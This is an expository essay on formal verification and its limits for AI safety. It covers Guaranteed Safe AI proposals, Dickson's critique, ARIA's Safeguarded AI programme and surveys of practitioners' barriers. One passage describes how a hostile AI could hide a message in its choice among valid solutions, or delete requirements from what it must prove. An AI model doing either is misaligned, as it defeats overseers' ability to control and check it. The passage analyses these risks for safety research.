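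*AutoSpec* (2024) treats the need for human-written specifications as the main limit on verifying neural networks, and presents a tool to generate them automatically. In experiments across four domains, the generated specifications outperformed those defined by experts. The tool saves labour, but someone still has to judge whether a generated specification matches what people want.

### What a definition of truthfulness or helpfulness would need

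Developers of language models ask for qualities that are harder to pin down than the presence of a pedestrian. Write M(p) for the answer that a model gives to a prompt p. A first attempt to specify truthfulness is that, for every prompt p,

every claim in M(p) is true.

To make this exact, someone would have to define which claims a text contains and formally describe the facts that make each claim true or false. The definition has to handle irony, quotations, and stories in which characters lie. The description of the facts has to cover whatever users ask about. Mathematicians have such a description for arithmetic. One that covered last week's election would need a complete and current record of events. People do not agree on what would make a claim like "the treaty was unfair" true.

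Even if someone solved both problems, a model that always returned an empty answer would satisfy the property, just as the program that always returned an empty list satisfied the first specification of sorting. An answer can also mislead without containing a false claim. If a user asks whether a medicine is safe to take with alcohol, the answer "many people have done so without trouble" may be true and still lead the user to harm.

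An engineer could choose a property that is easier to check, such as that no claim in M(p) contradicts a particular database. Checking it still requires a way to extract claims from text. The property also permits any falsehood on a subject the database doesn't cover, and where the database contains an error, it rules out the correct answer.

A definition of helpfulness would need a measure V(u, p, r) of how well an answer r serves a user u who typed the prompt p, and a threshold that V must reach. V depends on the user's purpose, which prompts often leave out, as the request to remove duplicates did. V also has to weigh benefits against each other. For example, a student who asks for the solution to an exercise may be better off with a hint, but may disagree that the hint is better.

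In practice, developers often replace V with a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between answers to score new ones. "Every answer scores above the threshold" is an exact statement, because a reward model is a definite function. But a proof of it would have the same weakness as a proof that relies on a specification network. If people tend to choose flattering answers, or the reward model scores unfamiliar answers inaccurately, a high score no longer means the answer is helpful. People can still grade answers one at a time, but those grades don't provide a property to prove for every prompt.

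### Ruling out what nobody wants

A specification can be useful without being complete, and programmers write partial ones every day. The programming newsletter Computer Things gives the example of a type signature, which might declare that a function turns whole numbers into whole numbers. In a language such as Haskell, the computer checks this specification automatically.

Wayne's point that no customer wants crashes or security holes also applies to lost data. His example is a version control system, which stores successive drafts of a file and should not randomly delete chapters of a user's book. An engineer could require that every chapter a user saves stay retrievable until that user deletes it, without defining what makes a book good or the program pleasant to use. This is probably the best reply to the specification view for ordinary software. A partial Φ can be worth proving even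 when nobody can write a complete one, because losing data can do a lot of damage even in software whose purpose nobody can formalise.

Some properties of a system may be worth proving even if nobody can write a complete specification Φ. For example, losing data can do a lot of damage even in software whose purpose nobody can formalise, so it may be worth proving that the software doesn't lose data.

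Partial specifications are weaker for perception. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) suggests filtering out false detections with a partial specification, such as a rule that pedestrians must be less than 9 feet tall. This filter does nothing about pedestrians the detector misses, and missing a pedestrian is usually more dangerous than detecting one who isn't there.

People can also easily overrate a partial specification. Lahiri describes one that the language model GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the output to occur in both inputs, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it strong, even though an empty output always satisfies it. An automated check exposed the flaw by altering the outputs in correct input-output pairs and measuring how many of the altered outputs the specification rejected. Developers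 can run this check before anyone has written the program, but they need examples of right answers and realistic wrong ones, so it still depends on people's judgement.

### When checking is easier than producing

It may be possible to state exactly what counts as a good result for a task even if nobody can write a program to do it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a search, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. Nobody can write down a general rule for finding proofs, so developers train networks to find them, and a proof assistant can check each proof.

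The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), argues that the ability to verify results best predicts what networks can learn to do well, because a network can then practise with a reward for success. If Karpathy is right, many of the tasks that networks do well have a usable test of success, which counts against the claim that learned behaviour is hard to specify just because it is learned.

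Telling parks from birds is different because there are only two possible answers. A fast program that could check whether any given label was right for any picture could also classify the picture, by checking "park" and then "bird". A complete specification in that form would therefore be a bird detector, and nobody would need to train one. The same holds for any task with few possible answers. A proof or a factorisation has far too many candidates to try, so checking an answer can be easy even when finding one is hard. Exact checks are therefore most promising where a network constructs something, such as a proof or a timetable, although some constructions, such as essays, have no such check.

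Checking also covers only one answer at a time. It does not prove that the network's answers will always pass, though other software can reject any that fail.

### Specifying the whole system instead

Seshia and colleagues have a more ambitious reply. They allow that specifying a learned component may be impossible if its task involves a version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. They propose that engineers specify the end-to-end behaviour of the whole system instead. For a car, the property might be that at every moment t while it is moving, and for every object o,

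distance(car, o, t) ≥ d,

where d is a minimum distance. The property mentions no neural network and needs no definition of a pedestrian, because the car has to keep its distance from everything.

However, a lorry can run into the back of a slow car whatever the car's software does. Proving the property therefore requires assumptions about other drivers, which belong to E, the model of the environment. In older applications such as device drivers, engineers could assume the environment might do almost anything within stated limits. Seshia and colleagues expect that doing this for rush-hour traffic would produce too many bug reports about situations that never arise. They add that it may be impossible even to define all the variables that matter. Engineers could learn a model of human drivers from data, but the proof would then depend on another learned component, whose accuracy would depend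 on the data.

The car's software acts on what its sensors and networks report, so a proof about real distances also has to make an assumption about perception, something like "the detector reports every object within 50 metres". Engineers can build a proof on that assumption, much as Wayne suggests checking a design by saying "just assume it can identify birds". To prove the assumption itself, they would need a mathematical account of how scenes become images. Without one, the assumption becomes part of the trusted base. Seshia and colleagues accept that the component may get only a "likely specification", which a tool infers from its behaviour. They want the car to monitor its assumptions as it drives, though it cannot easily monitor whether it has overlooked something.

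Experience with ordinary software gives reason to doubt such assumptions. *An empirical study on the correctness of formally verified distributed systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in verified systems. Only two were in the specifications, and by far the largest group came from false assumptions about the components around the verified code. The low number of specification errors is weak evidence about harder cases, because researchers had chosen to verify systems whose behaviour they could specify.

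End-to-end properties also suit some uses of language models better than others. If a model acts through other software, an engineer can require an employee's approval for every email that leaves the company, without defining helpfulness. If a model gives medical advice, the system outputs only text, and any harm depends on how a patient understands it and what the patient then does. An engineer could try to specify that the patient recovers instead, but then E would have to include the patient.

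## The view that AI will remove the barriers, for AI systems as well

Optimists claim that AI will soon write proofs cheaply enough for firms to verify ordinary software, and that it will also let people build AI that is provably safe. The second goal requires more than cheap proofs. For a sorting program, the property Φ is short and the environment model E hardly matters, but for an AI that designs molecules or advises patients, somebody has to supply both before a machine can look for a proof.

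### Why nobody has to trust the prover

In his December 2025 essay, Kleppmann predicts that AI will bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He says language models are already getting good at writing proofs. They still need a specialist to guide them, but Kleppmann can imagine full automation within a few years.

Kleppmann thinks writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models, even though they make mistakes, because the checker in a proof assistant rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. A formal proof is essentially a list of statements ending with the theorem. Each statement must be an axiom or follow from earlier statements by a fixed rule, such as the rule that allows Q after P and "P implies Q". The checker tests every line against these requirements, so the result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof.

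The model's error rate therefore affects how much computing time it takes to find a proof, but not whether the proof is correct. If 1 percent of a model's attempts are valid, and the attempts are independent, it needs 100 attempts on average to find a valid proof, and the failed attempts only waste computing time.

Checking a proof is also far easier than finding one, as Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) point out in *Provably safe systems*. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. But the checker for the proof language Metamath is only 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. They also expect models to shorten the search by splitting proofs into parts. A proof that takes 40 yes-or-no choices has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible combinations. If it splits into two separate parts of 20 choices each, there are only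 about 2.1 million combinations to try in total.

This argument fails if the model can change what it has to prove. A model that can't prove that a program sorts could delete that requirement and prove only that the program halts. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof but not the checker. People would control the specification, and AI would help them make it complete. Kleppmann imagines AI agents translating between formal specifications and ordinary language. He admits that subtleties could get lost but calls the risk manageable. When GPT-4 wrote a specification for finding the common elements of two lists, an empty output always satisfied it, which suggests that people would need good ways to check the translation.

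A valid proof also leaves the AI free to choose among all solutions that meet the specification. A hostile AI could use that freedom to hide a message or cause harm that the specification doesn't cover. If a million solutions pass, the choice of one can carry up to log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20 bits of information. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The AI could then only give the solution or decline, which carries at most one bit. Most programming tasks have many correct solutions, so the paper's looser alternative, limiting how much information the choice can carry, looks more practical.

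Kleppmann also expects AI to increase the demand for proof. Developers now have to review large amounts of code that no person wrote, and he would rather have the AI prove the code correct. Programmers could then ignore it, just as they ignore the machine code that a compiler produces. This changes his condition for when proof pays. If human review costs r per line and a proof makes it unnecessary, proof pays when

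c × n < B + r × n.

If bugs cost a firm $5 a line and review costs $2, a proof that prevents the bugs and replaces the review is worth up to $7 a line. The firm can drop the review only if the specification covers everything the reviewers were looking for, and Kleppmann accepts that writing the specification will become the main difficulty. He still counts this as progress, because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. He suspects that culture will soon be a bigger obstacle for firms than technology.

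### Proof as a way to control AI

Tegmark and Omohundro make the strongest version of the claim about AI systems. They argue that proof is the only guaranteed way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches human experts at any task, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. They would build this check into tamper-resistant hardware and extend it to physical devices, so that a drone would not take off without a proof of safety.

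Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy this way will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Instead, a network would learn a task, and AI would then turn what it had learned into ordinary code, perhaps using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers. They argue that this would sacrifice little performance, because the strength of neural networks comes from how well they learn, not from how they run. They concede that an AI might already have to be an AGI to explain all its own knowledge as code, and that waiting until then could be too late. Their alternative is to have a second AI examine the first one's network. Either way, an engineer would still need a specification to prove the resulting code correct.

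Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that no approach to safety without proofs will work. The theorem guarantees that a statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They conclude that a safety property without a proof must have some way to fail, which a powerful AI may find. This is reasonable for a computer that the axioms describe completely. For the physical world, the theorem guarantees only that an unprovable property fails in some structure that fits the axioms, and that structure need not be our world. A property may also have a proof that nobody has found. The theorem is a reason to want proofs, but it doesn't show that every other approach to safety will fail.

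### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, offer a broader and more cautious version. Tegmark, Omohundro and Seshia are among the authors. Their framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that connects the two. The guarantee can be a proof that the AI never violates the specification, but it can also be a limit on the probability. For an output a, the verifier might establish that, according to the world model,

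P(a violates the specification) ≤ ε.

No output takes effect until it passes the verifier. This extends the argument about untrusted provers from proofs to actions, so the AI itself can remain an unreadable neural network.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. World models range from none, through a trained simulator that nobody can interpret, to models formally derived from the laws of physics. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for people to read. One middle grade of specification uses neural networks to define human concepts, so it has the same weakness as the specification network for stop signs. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that an easily measured stand-in for harm may stop tracking harm once an AI optimises for it.

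They give a simple formula for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − δ)ⁿ.

Over 1,000 steps, the guarantee is only 37 percent if δ = 0.001, but 99.9 percent if δ = 0.000001. The value of δ has to come from evidence about the world because no proof inside the model can supply it.

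### An example: screening orders for DNA

Tegmark and Omohundro consider a terrorist group that uses an AGI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make its DNA, and spreads the virus with drones. Tegmark and Omohundro would require a proof of safety at every stage, including from the DNA synthesis machine.

Dalrymple and colleagues apply their framework to this case. The specification is to reject any sequence that someone could use to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and to accept sequences with beneficial uses. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. For each order, an AI "bioengineering agent" would work out what the sequence could produce and what the products could do to people, then try to construct a certificate that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative bound. If the certificate passed a check, the machine would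 make the DNA.

Elsewhere the same paper mentions a more modest goal, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Suppose regulators keep a list D of banned sequences. For every order s, the property is

if s contains a sequence in D, the machine does not make s.

Proving this requires no model of the human body. If the hardware is trustworthy, it is a property of the machine's software, and engineers could prove it much as they prove other properties of code. But it would not protect against a virus that isn't on the list, and the AGI in the terrorist scenario would presumably design a new one.

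### Dickson's objection

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal verification tool to check the onboard software for bugs that could make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or the effects of a faulty transistor. According to Dickson, about half of Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20 percent of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50 percent to 40 percent.

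Second, Dickson argues that the world models these proposals need do not exist. He thinks the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect someone is to simulate the virus and the whole body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require a detailed description of its initial state. When scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at that resolution would take about a million times as much. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They write in a footnote that even perfect physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

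Models of people and society are even further off. To prove that a chatbot's answer will not misinform anyone, a modeller would have to know who might encounter it, including people who later hear it in a speech or see it on social media. Misinformation is also hard to define, for much the same reasons that truthfulness is.

Dickson accepts that AI will help with proving theorems, as the machine-written proofs of 2026 have confirmed, but he doubts that it will supply the missing models in time. Experts have put millions of hours into physics, biology and brain mapping without producing them, and he sees an AGI as more experts of the same kind. His argument is less convincing if AI can do the work of vast numbers of experts at once. Still, biology depends on experiments as well as reasoning, so a better theorem prover doesn't show what an untested protein does in a cell.

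### The proponents' replies

Martinez Suñe, commenting on Dickson's article, objects that Guaranteed Safe AI does not depend on a failure rate of zero. The objection is fair with regard to Dalrymple and colleagues, whose framework allows for probabilities. Dickson's description better fits Tegmark and Omohundro, who describe hardware for which breaking the rules is "provably physically impossible".

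Ammann, who is also a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, answers the objection about models more directly. She argues that a world model can be inexact as long as it leaves out nothing that can happen. Let R be the set of things that could really follow from an AI's output, and M the set that the model allows. If

R ⊆ M, and every outcome in M is safe,

then every outcome in R is safe too. A model that only puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature, and it doesn't need a complete description of how the system started.

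She applies the same logic to viruses. To guarantee that a virus will not infect people, she writes, it is enough to pair each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair could let the virus in. This avoids having to simulate a body. If a virus has 30 proteins and human cells display 3,000, the test takes 90,000 small simulations. It would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which she accepts for the sake of caution.

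This makes the problem much smaller, but it isn't clear that the test is sound. Some viruses use several proteins together to enter a cell, so testing one pair at a time could miss them. A toxin can also do harm without infecting anyone, and the original specification covered toxic chemicals. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares the biology such proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann herself says that the wider defence system she would build on this test, including a store of antibodies against each threat, is beyond current capabilities.

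Human behaviour is a harder case. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing each person a set of possible behaviours and checking the specification against all of them. Making the set large enough is easy, because the model can allow people to do anything. But then the set includes a reader who misuses whatever a chatbot writes, and the verifier has to reject almost every useful answer. Shrinking the set safely requires knowing what people will not do. A commenter on Ammann's reply asked how anyone could construct such a set for human psychology. Ammann's essay already concedes much of this, calling safe chatbots an unpromising use of the approach and saying that specifying safety for natural language seems intractable.

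Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated harmful plans, the world must be predictable enough for people to build an accurate model of it. However, a verifier has to rule out every route to harm, whereas an attacker needs to predict only one. Their stronger general reply is that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and critics can examine them. Engineers can also set up a simpler backup system to take over when monitoring shows that an assumption has failed.

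Dickson also points out that a buyer with a valid proof about a DNA machine still can't tell whether the machine on the bench is the one the proof describes. Ammann would tie the proof to the device cryptographically, though she agrees that the buyer must then trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

The two sides disagree much less about verifying code. Dickson wants engineers to keep verifying software for AI systems and infrastructure. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to build verified software but says this is no substitute for work on AI safety. Even if AI proved every line of the code around a chatbot correct for free, the proofs would not rule out dangerous medical advice. Ammann sees the best prospects in fields with solid science behind them, such as electrical grids and supply chains. There, AI assistants could help experts write models and find gaps in them, much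 as they already help programmers with code.

### Where ARIA's programme stands in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed, with £59 million. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only behind "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs.

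The programme has since moved towards the claim about code. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple says the agency dropped its plan to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the project because general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the needed skills anyway. Ammann's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, which ARIA published in May 2026, reports that the £18 million set aside for that work went to proof and modelling tools instead. It also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

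ARIA also cancelled its second round of projects on physical systems, although the first round continues. One first-round team is working on supply chains for medicines. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that AI had advanced faster than the agency projected, disproving its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann now directs the programme and Dalrymple advises it. The agency is funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice describes a further call, open since September 2026, that offers each team £2.5 million to £3.5 million for software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. A separate team will attack each system to test it.

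ARIA attributes the change to speed and politics, so it is not evidence that world models are impossible. But projects on secure software will mostly test the claim about code. Under Ammann's thesis, the work would still extend to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, and the programme ends in late 2027. She expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, the trusted base will consist mainly of the specifications and assumptions, so part of the programme is devoted to tools that help people write and audit them.

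## Which barriers practitioners report

Ammann expects machines to take over the search for proofs. This would lead more firms to use formal methods only if the difficulty of writing proofs was a large part of what kept them away. Since the early 1990s, researchers have surveyed people in the field to find out what the barriers are. These surveys draw on far more people than one seller's sales calls or a textbook author's experience, but most respondents already used or studied formal methods, which affects the barriers they could notice.

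### Surveys before 2025

Davis and colleagues interviewed 31 people at nine US aerospace organisations, including Boeing, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration, for a 2013 poster, *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*. They sorted the answers into nine categories. Education came first with 27 responses, including calls for general awareness, training and more experts. Tools followed with 20 and the industrial environment with 16, while cost came last with 6. Eighteen of the 31 said their organisation had increased its use of formal methods over the previous five years. However, the researchers had chosen people and organisations with a known interest in formal methods or experience of them, so this growth is weak evidence about aerospace firms in general.

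In *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020) surveyed a larger and more mixed group. They advertised an online questionnaire in LinkedIn groups, mailing lists and newsletters from August 2017 to March 2019 and received 216 responses. They estimate that only 1 to 2 percent of the people they reached took part. Half of the respondents had applied formal methods in practice as engineers or consultants, and 36 had never applied them in any field.

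Respondents rated each of seven obstacles as no issue, a moderate challenge or a tough one. They considered scalability (whether the methods can handle large and varied systems) the toughest, followed by skills and education. They worried least about keeping proofs and specifications up to date. Respondents with more than three years' experience called scalability tough significantly more often than beginners did, so unfamiliarity with the methods doesn't explain that complaint.

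Gleirscher and Marmsoler compared their results with older surveys. Their conclusions were nearly identical to those Austin and Parkin reported in 1993 from 111 responses, mainly from British users of the specification languages Z and VDM. A quarter of a century later, engineers still struggled with the notation and the mathematics behind it, and organisations still resisted changes to their processes, although the tools had improved. Woodcock and colleagues collected data on 62 industrial projects for a 2009 study and observed that overheads fall when a team uses a method repeatedly, which fits Intel's experience with arithmetic circuits. All 62 projects had applied formal methods, so the data on how adoption went can't explain why other firms stayed away.

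For *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020) invited 170 experts in formal methods, and 130 replied, including three Turing Award winners. One question asked why industry doesn't use formal methods more widely and let each expert choose up to 12 of 17 possible reasons. The most common choice, at 71.5 percent, was that engineers lack proper training. Two reasons tied for second at 66.9 percent: academic tools have limitations and aren't professionally maintained, and formal methods aren't properly integrated into the industrial design process.

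Only 26.9 percent of the experts ticked the option about cost. When Garavel and colleagues asked directly about profitability, 58.5 percent answered that formal methods pay off in the medium and long term, 15.4 percent that they pay off immediately, and 2.3 percent that they bring no return. These experts have built careers on formal methods, so it would be surprising if many of them considered the methods unprofitable.

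### Thirty interviews about deductive verification

For the most detailed study, *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (October 2025), Brugger, Denis and Müller interviewed 30 people from 17 institutions for about an hour each. They asked about a project where verification had succeeded and one where it had failed, then about the hardest parts of the work, where proof is most and least useful, and the main barriers to wider use. They excluded one interview because the person lacked experience with deductive verification. One researcher labelled the passages in the other 29 by topic and grouped the labels into themes, which a second researcher reviewed.

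Only three of the 30 interviewees described themselves as software developers or proof engineers. Fourteen were students, mostly doctoral students, and 13 were senior researchers. Seventeen helped develop tools that they also used. The interviews are closer to industry than these figures suggest, because 27 of them covered projects at a company or with an industrial partner.

Brugger and colleagues counted how many interviewees raised each point. The interviews were open-ended, so someone who never mentioned cost may still think it matters, and a difference such as 12 against 11 means very little.

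Twenty-two of the 29 interviewees said a key test of whether proof is worthwhile is criticality, roughly how much harm a failure would do. Eight said it also matters how many people use the code. Ten weighed cost against benefit when they discussed barriers, and one of them called verification "ridiculously expensive". Another said that for most companies today it makes sense only in specific instances. These answers are close to Kleppmann's condition for when proof is worthwhile, although the interviewees gave no figures for the costs or the benefits.

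Nineteen interviewees said that verification demands a lot of expertise, and 12 described a steep learning curve. One interviewee described the work as "getting the computer to agree with you". Nine said that it requires a different way of thinking from ordinary programming. For example, a programmer may see at a glance that a loop works, but a verification tool often needs a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop and is strong enough to imply the result. Programmers rarely practise finding such statements.

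Interviewees reported several problems with specifications. Eleven said that verification is feasible only when the requirements are well defined, or that it has limited use when they are unclear. Seven said that requirements are difficult to express formally. Five had trouble finding the right strength for a specification, which has to be strong enough to be worth proving but not so strong that the proof becomes infeasible. Someone still has to check that the specification is good after the proof is finished, and one interviewee found specifications harder to understand than code.

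Brugger and colleagues were surprised that specification, not proof, was the bottleneck in some projects. One interviewee said the difficulty was getting an intention out of someone's head and into writing, formal or not. But twelve people counted the proof itself among the hardest parts of the work. A hard proof can also lead to a weaker specification. Five interviewees simplified the problem when they had trouble with a proof, which could mean dropping requirements from the specification. In such projects, easier proofs would help with both difficulties.

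Twelve interviewees raised proof maintenance, the work of repairing proofs after the code or its specification changes. Eight complained that proofs are unstable, meaning that a slight change to one definition can break seemingly unrelated proofs. Brugger and colleagues report a consensus that verification should target "frozen" code. "Consensus" seems a little strong, since only four interviewees said that proof suits code that changes little, but nobody seems to have argued the opposite.

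From all this, Brugger and colleagues derive five barriers:

- verification often costs more than it is worth to the firm,
- specifications and annotations take a great deal of effort,
- the work requires expertise and a distinct mindset,
- automation saves labour but takes control away from the engineer,
- proofs are hard to maintain as code evolves.

They also say that it helps a project to concentrate on the most critical components, start verification early, and use mature tools that fit the way the team already works. The advice to start early conflicts with the preference for frozen code. A team that waits until the code is stable may find that its structure makes proof difficult, but a team that starts early has to redo proofs whenever the design changes. Brugger and colleagues recommend a balance, but they did not compare projects that started early with projects that waited, so their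 interviews don't show when a team should start.

### Comparison with the textbook reasons

Textbooks usually explain the rare use of formal methods by cost, loss of flexibility, the expertise required and poor coverage of what users see. The studies support some of these reasons much more strongly than others. In the table, the second column gives the number of responses in a category, the fourth gives the share of experts who ticked an option, and the last gives the number of interviewees, out of 29, who raised the point.

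| Reason | Davis and colleagues | Gleirscher and Marmsoler | Garavel and colleagues | Brugger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise or training | 27 | second toughest of seven | 71.5% | 19 |
| Cost | 6 | not on the list | 26.9% | 10 |
| Change | 4 (uncertain requirements) | least tough of seven (maintaining proofs) | 8.5% (industry changes its practices too fast) | 12 (maintaining proofs) |
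| Tools | 20 | moderate to tough | 66.9% | 13 |

Lack of expertise is the best-supported barrier. It ranks first or second in the three older surveys and second to criticality in the interviews. Many of the respondents teach formal methods and may be inclined to blame a lack of teaching, but aerospace engineers also gave this answer. The barrier applies mainly to proofs about code, so it explains why verified code is rare better than it explains why so few firms check designs. Amazon's engineers learned to write and check designs in two to three weeks, and Brugger and colleagues excluded model checking from their study.

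Interviews by Brugger and colleagues also give some support to Sommerville's concern that clients cannot read a formal specification. Fifteen interviewees found it difficult to communicate with people who don't know verification. One felt they had to either ask colleagues to trust the result or lay out every issue. Most of the difficulty they described was in explaining what a proof has established, which happens after the client has agreed to the specification. None of the studies tested whether clients can spot a wrong specification.

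Cost is probably a bigger barrier than its low ranking suggests. Garavel and colleagues' option read "too costly, with no perceived immediate added value", so an expert who found the methods expensive but valuable had no reason to tick it. Gleirscher and Marmsoler left cost off their list, and several respondents wrote it in. Many of the more common complaints also involve cost. A steep learning curve means a firm pays months of salary before an engineer produces anything useful, and a shortage of experts makes the available ones expensive. The importance of criticality in the interviews makes sense only if proof is too expensive to use everywhere.

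The textbook claim that start-up costs and uncertain savings put managers off has more direct evidence. Ten of the experts who commented on profitability said that the initial investment prevents an immediate return, and one complained that nobody can quantify the benefits clearly. In aerospace, decision makers do not see the advantage of formal methods over testing, according to seven responses. Managers who see no advantage could reject formal methods even if they did not think them expensive.

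There is little support for the textbook claim that formal specification reduces flexibility because it clashes with agile development. Hardly any experts blamed the pace at which industry changes its practices. Loss of flexibility does come up in Brugger and colleagues' interviews, but as a problem of proof maintenance. Their interviewees accepted that requirements and code will change, but complained about what each change does to existing proofs.

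Gleirscher and Marmsoler's respondents, by contrast, rated maintainability the least difficult obstacle. This seems to be partly because they used many kinds of formal method. After a change, an engineer can often just rerun a model checker, but has to repair a written proof. Respondents who had used model checking in practice were relatively unlikely to call maintainability tough, while those who had used theorem proving were among the most likely. Maintainability is therefore a serious objection to deductive verification, but a weaker one to formal methods in general.

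The studies provide almost no evidence about user interfaces. Neither Gleirscher and Marmsoler nor Garavel and colleagues offered them as an option. The closest option on Garavel and colleagues' list, chosen by 36.9 percent of the experts, was that formal methods address relevant problems but only a small part of all problems. The projects in Brugger and colleagues' interviews mostly concerned algorithms, cryptography, security and systems code. People who work on such software rarely have to specify what makes a page clear or convenient, so their not mentioning interfaces isn't evidence against the textbooks.

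### Tools, workflows and organisations

Several of the most common complaints, most clearly those about tools, fall outside the usual four reasons. Sixteen of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees raised the speed of automated verifiers, mostly as a concern. One said that waiting more than ten seconds was annoying, and another that 30 seconds without meaningful feedback was unbearable. These delays matter because programmers are used to changing a line and seeing the effect almost immediately, and an engineer may have to run a verifier hundreds of times before a proof succeeds.

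Slow tools are easier to tolerate than tools that fail without explanation. When an SMT solver fails to prove a claim, the cause may be an error in the program, a weakness in the tool, or a true claim that the solver cannot handle. Interviewees found it hard to tell these apart. Nine saw automated tools as black boxes, and ten considered counterexamples from failed attempts useful. When automation fails, engineers need expertise in the solver as well as in their own program, even though automation is supposed to spare them from needing expertise. Gleirscher and Marmsoler also found that tool deficiencies were the top obstacle among respondents who planned to use formal methods less than before.

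Poor tools may also be a result of low adoption. In Garavel and colleagues' survey, 38.5 percent of the experts chose the statement that the market is too small for most companies, so academia should develop usable tools. Another 36.2 percent thought industry should build professional tools and public research only prototypes. If academia and industry each wait for the other to build better tools, the tools stay immature, which keeps the market small.

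Practitioners also often complain that formal methods are hard to integrate into their daily work. Nine of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees had to change their code because a tool did not support some feature of the programming language. Eight found it hard to connect verified code to unverified code, since a proof about a function often assumes that other code calls it correctly. One interviewee, who worked with a tool that generates code together with its proof, reported that engineering teams refused to put the code into their repository because it looked horrible.

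Some barriers are organisational. Of the experts Garavel and colleagues surveyed, 62.3 percent thought that developers are reluctant to change how they work, 57.7 percent that managers are unaware of formal methods, and 56.2 percent that many companies pay too little attention to quality and security. Similarly, Galois found that its clients saw almost no value in having fewer bugs. In US aerospace, four responses included the complaint that formal methods earn no credit towards certification. A manufacturer that has to run all the required tests anyway can treat proof only as an extra expense.

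### Firms that never considered formal methods

Nearly all of these people had used or studied formal methods, or at least knew of them. Almost none came from the typical software firm, which has never considered formal methods. Davis and colleagues included some people who knew of formal methods but had not used them, and Gleirscher and Marmsoler included 36 who had not used them. But anyone who answers a long questionnaire on formal methods already has some interest in the subject.

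The firms missing from the interviews probably make the specification problem look smaller than it is. Suppose the developers of a hospital booking system cannot say exactly what it should do, so they never start a verification project and no researcher interviews them. Interviewees have mostly worked on software with requirements clear enough to formalise, so they report problems that arise later, such as slow solvers and broken proofs.

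The choice of options has a similar effect. Garavel and colleagues' list of 17 reasons did not include the difficulty of writing specifications, so their experts could not rank it. In answer to a different question, 75.4 percent thought formal methods were likely to be most useful for capturing and formalising requirements. Hall's experience with specification errors suggests that the same activity can be both the hardest and the most valuable part of the work. According to Gleirscher and Marmsoler, Snook and Harrison interviewed representatives of five companies in 2001 and concentrated on how hard formal specifications are to understand, create and use, but five companies are too few to show how common the problem is.

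The reason people give for what they do is also not necessarily the cause. If researchers had surveyed the engineer who brought TLA+ to Amazon before he changed his mind about formal methods, they would presumably have recorded cost as the barrier, when the actual obstacle was his untested belief about cost.

Data on intentions are also hard to interpret. Gleirscher and Marmsoler found that respondents with more experience of a kind of formal method were more likely to plan to use it again. Experience may have persuaded them, in which case training would increase adoption. Or people who disliked the method may have given it up before gaining much experience. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow similar firms over time, give some of them training or better tools, and compare what the firms did. None of these studies did this.

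### Answers from after AI provers arrived

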